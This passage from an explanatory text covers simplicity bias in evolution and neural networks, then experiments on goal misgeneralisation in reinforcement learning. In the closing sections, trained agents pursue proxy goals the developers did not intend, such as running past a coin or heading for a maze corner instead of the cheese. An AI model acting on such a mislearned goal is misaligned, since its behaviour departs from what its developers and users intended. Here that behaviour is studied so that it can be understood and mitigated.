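The prediction that Dingle and colleagues tested on seals' teeth and other models puts this dependence into a formula. If P(x→y) is the probability that a mutation changes form x into form y, then

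P(x→y) ≤ 2^(−aK(y|x) − b)

K(y|x) is the conditional complexity of y given x, the length of the shortest program that produces y when x is available. If x is "abb" and y is "abbabbabb", the program only has to repeat x three times. The researchers estimated K(y|x) by subtracting the compressed size of x from the compressed size of x and y together. The constants a and b have the same role as in the bound for random inputs.

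Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0, and that a form takes 30 bits to describe from scratch but only 5 bits given its immediate predecessor. A mutation in an unrelated form can produce it with a probability of at most 2^(−30), or about one in a billion. Once the predecessor has evolved, the limit rises to 2^(−5), or about 3%. A series of small steps can therefore make a complicated form quite likely, although each intermediate form also has to survive.

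Like the original, this bound is only an upper limit, and it ranks changes by probability better than it predicts their exact probabilities. In a model of the chemical reactions behind a daily biological clock, about 95% of the starting forms showed the expected pattern, with changes becoming rarer as their conditional complexity increased.

A map that multiplies the genotype by a table of random numbers gave a more surprising result. It has no overall bias toward simple outputs, yet for 88% of the starting forms, the more information an output took to describe given the current one, the less likely mutations were to produce it. The correlation was weak, averaging about −0.2, but it suggests that a process can favour small departures from its present state without favouring simplicity in general.

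### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor and kept them in identical conditions. They feed on a limited supply of glucose, but the liquid they grow in also contains plenty of citrate. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, notes that the inability to feed on citrate when oxygen is present partly defines *E. coli* as a species.

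After 15 years, bacteria in one population evolved this ability, and their descendants came to dominate that population. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, reported that none of the other eleven populations had evolved it after 30 years. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* describes how the population split into sugar specialists and bacteria that used both foods. The ability was valuable because it gave access to a plentiful food, but that did not make it evolve any sooner.

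For citrate use, the twelve results have an effective number of outcomes of about 1.33, so they are highly concentrated on one outcome. But nobody could have predicted in 1988 which population would be the exception.

If every population had the same constant chance of evolving citrate use each year, one success in about 345 population-years would suggest a median wait of roughly 240 years. A single event is very weak evidence, so the true median could be several times shorter or far longer. The chance also may not have been constant. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* found that an earlier mutation in a gene called gltA had helped the first, weak citrate users avoid extinction. That mutation was already beneficial because it improved growth on acetate, another food source. Selection for growth on acetate, rather than neutral drift, therefore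 helped citrate use evolve.

*Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* points out that biologists use "contingency" both for an event that is simply unlikely and for one that is likely only after some other event. The citrate result may involve both. A long wait alone cannot distinguish them, so evidence about earlier mutations, such as the one in gltA, is important.

The interpretation is still disputed. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, write that Lenski at first thought all twelve populations were following the same path and changed his view after the citrate users appeared. They question how strongly the trait's rarity in his flasks supports contingency, because they and a colleague had obtained it much more readily in earlier experiments that selected directly for citrate use. How easily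 an outcome repeats can therefore depend on the conditions.

Other experiments have produced more repeatable results. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* reports extreme parallelism between populations, along with many mutations that were useful only because of earlier ones. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* found that a population's history affected its final genotype but not its final phenotype. We would expect this when selection strongly favours one phenotype that many genotypes can produce.

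### When selection overrides the order of arrival

A rough calculation shows how large a fitness advantage has to be to make up for rarity. A new mutant with a small advantage s usually dies out by chance while it is still rare, and takes over a large population with a probability of only about 2s. If mutants arise one at a time, the odds that the rare form takes over before the common one are therefore about

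(φ_rare / φ_common) × (s_rare / s_common) to 1

In the RNA example, the first ratio is about 1/45, so the rare structure would need 45 times the advantage of the common one, or 9% instead of 0.2%, to have an even chance. The simulated biomorphs were less sensitive to fitness than earlier calculations of this kind would suggest, partly because different genotypes in the neutral set produce different mutants.

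Selection can offset only a limited difference in how often mutants arise, because a mutant's probability of taking over cannot exceed 1. A common mutant with an advantage of 0.2% takes over about once in every 250 times it arises. Even a rare mutant that was certain to spread would usually lose if it arose less than 1/250 as often as the common one. Selection can overcome differences of 10 or 100 times, but the differences between RNA structures span many orders of magnitude, far beyond this limit.

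The order of arrival also matters less in a population that is large and diverse enough to contain both forms from the start. If NLμφ is above 1 for the rare form, that form arises at least about once per generation, and the fitter form will normally win. With φ = 10^(−8), this requires more than 100 million mutants per generation. The fitter form can also win in a smaller population if the environment stays stable for long enough and the first form to take over does not block the way to the other.

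Selection is most powerful when each small step towards a rare form brings an advantage. Dawkins illustrated this with a monkey typing the 28 characters of "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". On a keyboard with 27 keys, the chance of typing them all correctly at random is about one in 10^40. If each correct character is kept, the monkey needs an average of 27 keystrokes per character, or about 750 in total.

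Real fitness need not increase with every change of shape. Martin and colleagues traced a route of 13 mutations from a dot to a beetle-shaped biomorph. With 18 possible mutations at each step, the chance of following that exact route at random is about 5 in 10^17. They also found a longer route with fewer changes of shape, because many of its mutations were neutral. Selection can follow such a route more easily, since fewer intermediate shapes have to be improvements. Neutral drift can therefore help selection reach a form that would be very hard to find by chance.

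Mammal teeth suggest that selection can also work against the bias for a very long time. Mutations tend to simplify teeth, but Dingle and colleagues cite evidence that teeth have become more complex in most mammal groups. They suggest the bias may have slowed this trend, since complex molars seem to have taken unusually long to evolve. Some groups appear to have evolved simpler teeth again where diet no longer required complex ones.

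## Which functions neural networks compute, at random and after training

Neural networks allow experiments that biologists can rarely do with organisms. Researchers can draw a network's weights at random millions of times, train it from thousands of starting points, and weaken its bias towards simple functions to see what changes.

### Weights as genotypes

In the comparison with biology, a network's weights correspond to a genotype, the function it computes to a phenotype, and low loss to high fitness. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* applies to networks the same upper bound on the probability of complicated outputs that fits RNA structures. One of its co-authors, the physicist Ard Louis, also worked on several of the RNA studies.

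The comparison with evolution is weaker for how change happens, because gradient descent, unlike mutation, moves toward lower loss and adjusts all the weights together. If an improvement needs small changes to a thousand weights, each of which helps a little, gradient descent can make them all in one step, while a population would need a thousand mutations. But where no small change helps, gradient descent has no direction to follow. Training may therefore easily reach some functions that are rare among random weights and have difficulty reaching some common ones.

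Training also differs from evolution in that it changes one network rather than a population. The network computes a single function at any moment, so there are no rival variants to select among. However, networks usually start from random weights, whereas a population inherits its starting point from its ancestors, so training usually begins with a function that random weights produce.

### Drawing networks at random

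Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis ran the original sampling experiment in 2018 on a network small enough that they could record its whole function. The network took seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and gave one answer, also 0 or 1. There are 2^7, or 128, possible combinations of inputs, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) such lists. The network had two layers of 40 units between its inputs and its answer, which was enough to express almost all of these functions.

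The researchers drew random weights up to ten billion times, ran each network on all 128 inputs and counted how often each list came up. They then estimated the complexity of the lists with the Lempel–Ziv method. All the common functions turned out to be simple. If we rank the functions from most to least common, the one at rank r had a probability of about

1 / (r × ln 2^128), or 1 / (88.7 r)

so the most common function came up in about 1.1% of draws, and the thousandth in about one draw in 89,000.

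If the same rule held for every function, the probabilities would span 39 orders of magnitude. About 10^19 functions, fewer than one in 10^19 of those possible, would share half of the total probability. The draw would be far more concentrated than a uniform one, but its result would still be unpredictable. Most of this is extrapolation, because ten billion draws can cover only about ten of the 39 orders of magnitude.

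The researchers could not list every function that a larger photograph-classifying network can compute, so they examined the labels that random networks gave to 1,000 pictures. A set of labels was more probable when few of the pictures would change label if altered slightly.

### Weakening the bias

Random networks favour simple functions and trained networks generalise well, but some other property of networks might explain why they generalise. Mingard and colleagues (2025) addressed this by changing the strength of the bias towards simple functions, again using functions of seven inputs.

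Their networks had ten layers of 40 units, each with an output between −1 and 1. The researchers drew the weights from a bell curve and varied its standard deviation, the weight scale, from 1 to 8. Similar inputs stay similar as they pass through layers with small weights, but large weights amplify slight differences until similar inputs can get unrelated answers. Changing the weight scale has little effect on the more common ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights of a ReLU layer by eight mostly makes the output eight times as large, which doesn't change a yes-or-no answer.

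At scale 1, each level of complexity had about the same total probability, as in the earlier toy example with 100 levels. At scale 8, almost all the random networks computed complicated functions. Each of the simplest functions was still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the far greater number of complicated ones. The average function has a probability of only 3 × 10^−39, so any given one of the simplest would turn up about once in 30 trillion draws.

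The researchers then trained networks at both scales on 64 of the 128 inputs until they got every answer right, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit such a training set. A learner that picked uniformly among them did no better than chance, as we would expect from the parody about addition. Across 1,000 random starts, networks at scale 1 made far fewer errors than those at scale 8 when the target function was simple. The scale 1 networks usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the scale 8 networks usually learned a more complicated one. Both did badly on very complicated targets.

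The weight scale also affects where gradient descent starts and how it proceeds, so the bias might not explain the whole difference. But the researchers used random networks alone to predict the main trends in the complexity of the trained networks' functions at both scales. For each level of complexity, they calculated the probability that the functions with the fewest errors would fit the training cases, then multiplied it by the level's share of random networks. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m randomly chosen training cases with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. If it is wrong on a tenth of inputs, it has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 cases.

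Larger weight scales also made networks generalise worse on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. In larger models, the best strength of simplicity bias seems to depend on the task. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted the bias of CLIP, a family of models trained on images and text. They measured the bias as the ratio of a model's sensitivity to gradual changes across an image to its sensitivity to fine detail. In one model, smoother units raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42. Models with a stronger bias did better on images unlike those in training but were worse at resisting tiny alterations designed to fool them.

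### Gradient descent against random sampling

Even if random weights usually produce simple functions, training might favour different ones. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small batch of training examples. The researchers trained networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 images and stopping once a network got them all right. They recorded its answers on 100 other images and counted each of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible sets of answers as a function. They estimated how often gradient descent finds each function from a million runs, each starting from different random weights.

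They also needed the probability that random weights produce each function, given that the weights fit all 10,000 training images. Random weights almost never fit so many, so the researchers couldn't sample them directly. They instead used a Gaussian process, which a computer can sample easily. This mathematical model matches a random network exactly when the network's layers are infinitely wide.

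The two distributions were very similar. In both, the same few tens of functions held 90% of the probability. The two probabilities for each of these functions usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of about 10^−30. On average, gradient descent got 1.88% of the test images wrong and the Gaussian process got 1.61% wrong. The researchers found similar, though sometimes looser, agreement with other kinds of network, other versions of gradient descent, and data that included clothing images and film reviews.

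These few tens of functions may differ very little. The networks misclassified some images much more often than others, and their errors on different images were roughly independent. Five images, each with an even chance of either answer, would be enough to produce 32 (2^5) equally likely functions that agree on the other 95 images.

A Gaussian process only approximates a network of ordinary width, so other researchers tested such networks directly. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more space than those that don't. They repeatedly drew random weights until a network fitted a small training set, and reported that such networks generalised about as well as trained ones. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) explains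 that this hypothesis makes similar predictions to the view that gradient descent acts as a random sampler, because networks usually start from weights drawn from a uniform distribution or a bell curve.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the similarity to a poor choice of starting weights. With each method, they obtained 2,000 networks that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, gradient descent reached 83.6% accuracy on new images, and random sampling reached 82.8%. Those weights were so large that the loss became tiny once a network classified all 16 images correctly, so gradient descent could barely improve it further. With a standard starting scale, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while random sampling did no better than before. Functions that generalise that well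 must therefore be a small minority of those that fit the 16 images. Peleg and Hein also found that wider networks generalised better only if they were trained by gradient descent.

Other evidence supports the volume hypothesis. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) reports that in a small network, typical settings that fitted the training data did much better on new examples than a typical trained network. Pakman and colleagues noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, while a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues that favoured the hypothesis had used many more. Random sampling quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows, since a random function gets all 32 yes-or-no answers right only about once in four billion tries.

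To study larger sets, Pakman and colleagues borrowed a method from physics that estimates how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Each weight in their networks was either 1 or −1, and the method moves between settings by flipping a few weights at a time. It avoids combinations it has already visited often, so it can reach extremely rare ones. The table shows how accurately their basic network, which had about 76,000 weights, sorted new images into ten categories.

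| Training images | Digits: random sampling | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random sampling | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient descent's lead fell from about 30 points to 13.5 for digits, and from 27 to 9 for clothing. For a deeper network on digits, however, it rose from 8.3 points with 300 images to 12.6 with 600. The map's bias therefore explains much of why networks generalise, but gradient descent adds its own bias, at least in networks this small, and that bias matters most when data are scarce.

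In the coin game, though, more levels with the coin in its usual place would not determine what an agent should do when the coin is elsewhere. Gradient descent and random sampling could give the same answers in familiar cases and still favour different behaviour in unfamiliar ones.

### More data, different functions

More data can also lead a network to rely on different features. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by treating learning as compression. Suppose we want to record the correct labels for N examples in as few bits as possible. We can write down a rule that predicts the labels, followed by whatever corrections it needs. If the rule takes L bits to describe and costs D more bits per example than perfect knowledge of the probabilities would, the total is

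L + N × D

plus an amount that is the same for every rule. This resembles the trade-off in singular learning theory, except that the cost of complexity stays fixed as the data grow.

One of their examples is a network that has to tell water birds from land birds, in photographs where water birds usually appear in front of water. With invented costs, three rules might compete:

| Rule | L (bits) | D (bits per example) |
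|---|---|---|
| Look only at the background | 100 | 0.5 |
| Look only at the bird | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Look at the bird, and work out where the photograph was taken | 10,000 | 0 |

The background rule is favored up to 2,250 examples, the rule that looks only at the bird is favored from 2,250 to 90,000, and the most complicated rule is favored beyond that. The most complicated rule predicts best in familiar places because it uses clues about which birds live there, but it may fail in a new place. More data would therefore make the network more reliable in new places at first and less reliable later.

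The variety of the data matters too. If the photographs included more ducks on dry land, the background rule might require 1 extra bit per example instead of 0.5, and the network would switch to using the bird after 1,000 examples instead of 2,250.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory with images of handwritten digits, where a network had to judge whether each digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue. Small watermarks were a better clue, but using them meant memorising many arbitrary patterns. As the training set grew, the networks switched between relying on colour, shape and watermarks much as the theory predicted. The test used artificial images, in which the researchers could control how complex and useful each clue was.

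The theory assumes that training finds the simplest rule, however hard the search. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, studied parity problems, where the search is hard. Someone secretly picks about half the bits in a string, and the answer depends on whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. The network has to learn from examples which bits count. For a string of 20 bits, there are 184,756 ways to pick ten, so specifying the right choice takes fewer than 18 bits of information. Gradient descent struggles to learn these functions despite their short descriptions, because no bit helps to predict the answer until the network combines it with all the others that count.

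Paren compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons, a simpler kind of network. The transformers coped better with wrong labels but had trouble with long parities, while the simpler networks kept improving on these as the data grew. When training steps were limited, extra data could make transformers worse. In one comparison, Paren doubled the transformer's width and the number of steps and raised the number of examples from 8,000 to 240,000, and accuracy on new strings fell. The smaller run went through each example about 320 times and the larger one about 20 times. With large training sets, accuracy on the training examples was also low, so those transformers were still learning slowly instead of memorising. The harm from extra data shrank but did not disappear when Paren increased the training steps in proportion to the data.

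The transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the simpler networks and used different training settings, so the type of network may not explain all of the contrast. Even so, the experiments show that more data does not always move a network towards more complicated functions, because the network also needs enough training to learn them.

### Moving among equally good settings

A network's weights can change without affecting its function, much as an RNA sequence can drift without changing its structure. If two units in the same layer swap all their connections, the network still computes the same function. A layer of 40 units can be ordered in about 8 × 10^47 ways. With ReLU units, doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it also leaves the function unchanged. These changes enlarge the neutral set of almost every function by a similar factor, so they create much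 redundancy but little bias toward particular functions.

Some researchers think training favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. This would resemble the way large populations evolve towards genotypes that tolerate mutations. Networks in flat regions often generalise better. But as Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis point out, rescaling the weights can turn a flat region into a sharp one without changing the function. Flatness alone therefore cannot explain which functions are common.

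Gradient descent still pushes a network to change after it gets every answer right, so continued training is not pure drift either. Raising the probability a network gives the correct label from 60% to 99%, for example, lowers its loss on that example from about 0.51 to about 0.01, even though its answer was already right. In the odd-and-even experiment, Mingard and colleagues let one version of gradient descent go through the data another 64 times after it had fitted every image. It still favoured much the same functions as random sampling, and the resulting networks got 1.53% of the test images wrong on average.

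Separate training runs could end in isolated regions of the space of weights or in one connected region. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, investigated this in 18 language models. They left each model's weights unchanged and trained a "shift", a list of numbers for each layer that they added to the layer's output whatever the input was. They trained shifts for nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or returning the last word of the input, using three different seeds for each behaviour. They then tested five evenly spaced points on the straight line between two shifts for the same behaviour. Even at the worst of these points, the models typically kept 99% of the improvement that the shifts had produced.

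We would not normally expect this of two networks trained separately from scratch, because they might compute the same function with their units in different orders. Averaging their weights would then combine units with different roles. The shifts avoid this problem because they all act on the same unchanged model. The finding therefore applies to a small set of added numbers, and does not show that straight paths connect models after training has changed all their weights.

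The connected regions differed in size, and random search found the larger ones more easily. Gröger and colleagues measured each region's width by how far they could rotate and rescale the shift before it lost half its effect. They also made 300 random changes to each model's weights at several sizes, and checked whether the most promising ones reliably improved a behaviour. This search succeeded in none of the quarter of cases with the narrowest regions, and in 17% of the quarter with the widest. Random mutation likewise reaches phenotypes with large neutral sets more easily.

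In these experiments, networks trained from different seeds shared a behaviour that was specified in advance and rewarded in training. They might still differ in behaviour that training did not specify, as the six runs of the speech recogniser did on unfamiliar recordings.

### From functions to goals

All these experiments concern how likely a network is to compute particular functions, not how likely it is to have particular goals. The probability of a goal is the sum of the probabilities of all the functions that correspond to it. Suppose one function with a probability of 5% corresponds to goal A, and 1,000 functions with a probability of 0.05% each correspond to goal B. The most common function corresponds to A, but B is ten times as likely overall. Nobody has calculated this for a real network, because it requires a way to decide which goal, if any, each function corresponds to.

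Most of the functions in these studies have no goal, including a list of 128 answers and a network that sorts odd digits from even ones. The comparison of gradient descent with random sampling also used test images of the same kind as the training images, which is like testing the coin-game agent only on levels with the coin in its usual place. The bird classifier is closer to the coin game, because a duck standing in a field would get one label based on the bird and another based on the background. But it only labels pictures and doesn't act toward a goal.

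Random weights are also the wrong starting point for a language model, because the effect of later training depends on what the model has already learned. Gröger and colleagues took saved versions of one language model from different stages of its original training and tried to use shifts to make it write in 42 non-Latin scripts. The shifts worked for only seven or eight scripts after the model had trained on nine billion tokens (words or parts of words), and for about 40 after 105 billion.

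## Which goal an agent learns when training allows several

To study goals rather than functions, researchers train agents on levels consistent with several goals, then test them on levels where those goals conflict. Early experiments showed that an agent could learn the wrong goal. Researchers later varied the mix of levels, the order of training and the seed to find out what determines which goal an agent learns.

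### Moving the coin now and then

Langosco and colleagues used a coin game to give one of the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Their agents ran past the coin when it was not in its usual place. They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Moving it in just 2% of the levels made agents much more likely to pursue it in the test levels, and moving it in more levels increased this further.

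A few moved coins are enough to rule out "go right", but a vast number of other rules still fit. As in the addition example, a near-uniform draw from these rules would nearly always pick an arbitrary one, such as going for the coin only in levels that closely resemble the ones where it had moved. The agents mostly learned to get the coin, which suggests that a few simple goals hold most of the probability and that the moved coins shifted probability from one of these goals to another.

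Another of their agents, a mouse in a maze, trained with its cheese always in the upper right corner and learned to go to the corner. When the researchers then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

A single agent can also learn two different wrong goals. The coin-game agents had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimates were highest just before it. The actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value the wall, so there is no single answer to which goal training picked for this agent.

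### How often the goals have to conflict

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines how common "distinguishing" levels must be in training before an agent learns the intended goal. A level is distinguishing if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still score badly on the intended one.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal does as well as possible in all the other levels, so its average reward is at most α below the best. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing, its average reward is at most 0.01 below the best. If training only guarantees an average reward within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, then training may produce this agent.

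Training can instead aim to minimise an agent's worst-case regret. Regret in a level is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent earns. In minimax-regret training, a second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. A mouse that ignores its cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels until the mouse's behaviour changes. The researchers proved that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average reward after deployment will be within ε of the best possible, for any mix of levels that were available to the adversary.

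The theorems concern what is possible, so the researchers ran experiments to see what training produces. They built three maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. In two of the games, "cheese in the corner" and "keys and chests", agents trained on a fixed mix learned the intended goal only when the share reached about 10%. In the third game, where the mouse could aim for either the cheese or a dish that usually held it, about 1% was enough.

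Regret-based training usually needed fewer distinguishing levels than training on a fixed mix of levels. In "cheese in the corner", every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. The best method let the adversary edit levels as well as choose them, and gave it the value of the highest possible reward in each level. This method worked in all three games even when one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But in most real tasks nobody knows the highest possible reward. When the adversary had to estimate it from past attempts, the same method did worse in "keys and chests" than training on a fixed mix.

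The odds of learning each goal therefore depend heavily on the training levels, even when the network and the reward stay the same. Developers can use this only if they can create situations where the goals conflict and reward the right behaviour in them. The researchers assumed they could do both. This would be much harder for a general-purpose assistant, although an adversary can find some conflicts that the designers did not foresee.

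### Preferences that training did not specify

Most experiments on goal misgeneralisation test one or two conflicts per agent. Brown and Young (2026) measured hundreds in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach a coloured shape in 8 × 8 mazes. The shape could be a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue, which makes 12 possible goals. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step.

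The researchers trained twelve agents on one goal each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy on a second goal, either red or black. This gave 108 agents, 96 of them trained in two stages. For the tests, the researchers added a new colour and two new shapes, so there were 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 mazes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

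Training never rewarded an agent for choosing between two unfamiliar objects, so its choices could have been inconsistent. It might have favoured A over B, B over C and C over A. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The probability that the agent picks A over B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, not counting near-ties. This average covers 298 agents, because it includes 190 more that the researchers trained for a later part of the study. If each pair had been a separate accident, the scores would have been right about half the time.

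An agent's choices among hundreds of pairs therefore reduce to a ranking of 24 objects. It is reasonable to call this ranking the agent's preferences, but the ranking doesn't show that the network stores a goal separately from its habits. An agent that simply moved towards whatever most resembled its training goal would also produce a ranking.

Shape usually ranked above colour. For example, an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. Diamonds were an exception, since an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. The cross was the most influential feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least.

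Preferences from the first stage also lasted through the second. One agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still sought out blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses far less than an agent that had trained only on the cross. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that already expects food when a light comes on learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light.

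Because of this effect, reversing the two stages could change the final preferences considerably if the goals shared a feature. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young tried to predict these preferences without looking at the agent, using only the list of goals it had trained on. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with 10 numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. An object's features form a list φ with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. The object's value to the agent is

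v = φ · Sw

where S is a table that determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature, and how far training on one feature affects others. If the object is alone in a maze, the agent reaches it with probability p = e^v / (1 + e^v).

In each simulated stage, w changes in whatever direction most increases p plus a bonus, τ times the entropy of the outcome, which stops p from going all the way to 1. The rate of change is

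(1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ

Here φ describes the training goal, and Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped. Training on a goal raises its value v until it reaches 1/τ, and the goal's features share the increase in proportion to how strongly the agent responds to them. If an earlier stage has already raised the value of one feature, the features share a smaller increase.

Suppose, for simplicity, that all values start at zero and no feature affects another. The fitted τ of 0.698 gives a target of about 1.43, and the fitted strengths are roughly 4.5 for red, 8.9 for the cross and 3.5 for the diamond. An agent that trains on a red cross divides 1.43 between red and the cross in the ratio 4.5 to 8.9, so red gets 0.48 and the cross gets 0.95. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

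| Training history | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

In the third row, red is already worth 0.80 when the second stage begins, so only 0.63 remains to be shared, and the cross gets 0.42. Given a choice between a green diamond and a green cross, this agent would choose the diamond about 55% of the time. If the two stages were reversed, it would choose the cross about 63% of the time.

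The full method has 57 adjustable settings, which Brown and Young fitted once for all 298 agents. The 190 extra agents had trained with distractors, objects that earned no reward. The next table shows how well the method predicted agents left out of the fitting. Its figures are KL divergences, which measure how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones. A perfect prediction scores 0.

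| Method | Fitted on three quarters of pipelines, tested on the rest | Fitted on one-stage agents, tested on two-stage | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

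The second column is the most impressive because the method had to predict the effects of a second training stage after seeing only agents trained in one stage. Ignoring the earlier stage made the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages made only a small difference. Order can matter a lot for particular pairs of goals without explaining much of the overall variation.

A method that fitted a separate score for each object directly to each agent's choices would still have a divergence of about 0.092. Latent policy gradients had a divergence of 0.151 on the full data, so they closed nearly four fifths of the gap between equal guessing and this limit. They predicted which object an agent would favour in 88% of pairs, or 79% by a measure that excludes runs in which the agent reached neither object.

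### One run for each training history

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that the many combinations of colours and shapes partly make up for this. Red and blue, for instance, each use one channel of the image, so they should have similar effects, and their fitted strengths are close, at 4.5 and 4.8.

This argument works for the broad patterns. If luck alone had determined the preferences, nobody could have predicted those of unseen agents from their training histories, so the successful predictions must reflect some bias in how the agents learn. But the remaining error could come from luck or from flaws in the method, and with one run per history, we can't tell which. Individual cases, such as the agent that kept preferring blue diamonds, are even weaker evidence. The 96 two-stage agents are also not fully independent. They are copies of only 12 original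 agents, so an accident in one original run could affect all eight of its copies.

More testing would not solve this. Each agent played 27,600 test mazes, which measure its preferences quite precisely but don't show what another seed would have produced.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, ran into this problem with a language model that had to decide when to speak up in a group conversation. They compared a reward for correct decisions only with one that added a bonus if the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. They measured that dependence by checking how much better the model kept to its original decision when given half of its real reasoning than when given neutral filler. They trained the model three times with each reward, changing only the seed.

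| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| With a bonus for using reasoning | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

The averages differ by about 0.056, but the three runs with the simpler reward span 0.18. A researcher who ran only seed 2 would have concluded that the bonus had a large effect, and one who ran only seed 3 that it backfired. All six results, including the negative one, were statistically significant when tested across many conversations. The study measured reliance on reasoning rather than a goal, and three seeds are too few to estimate the spread well. Even so, it shows how easily a researcher with a single run could mistake luck for an effect of the reward.

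### A thousand agents that differ only in their seed

Langosco and colleagues had also tested colour against shape and found the opposite of what Brown and Young did. Their agents trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which looked like a preference for colour.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek investigated this with over 1,000 agents in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They noticed that the original game shrank its images before the agent received them, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze with clearly visible objects, which cut training from 40 hours to 40 minutes. They then trained 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the random seed.

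Most of these agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers made the line green, many chose the line, while others still chose the gem. Nearly all the agents remained competent. Judged by this test alone, some seeds had produced a preference for shape and others for colour.

The researchers traced much of the difference to how the agents receive colour. They receive each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red grid or the green one. A green line looks just like the yellow line it was trained to find if the agent relies on the green grid, but hardly stands out to an agent that relies on the red grid, which goes for the gem instead.

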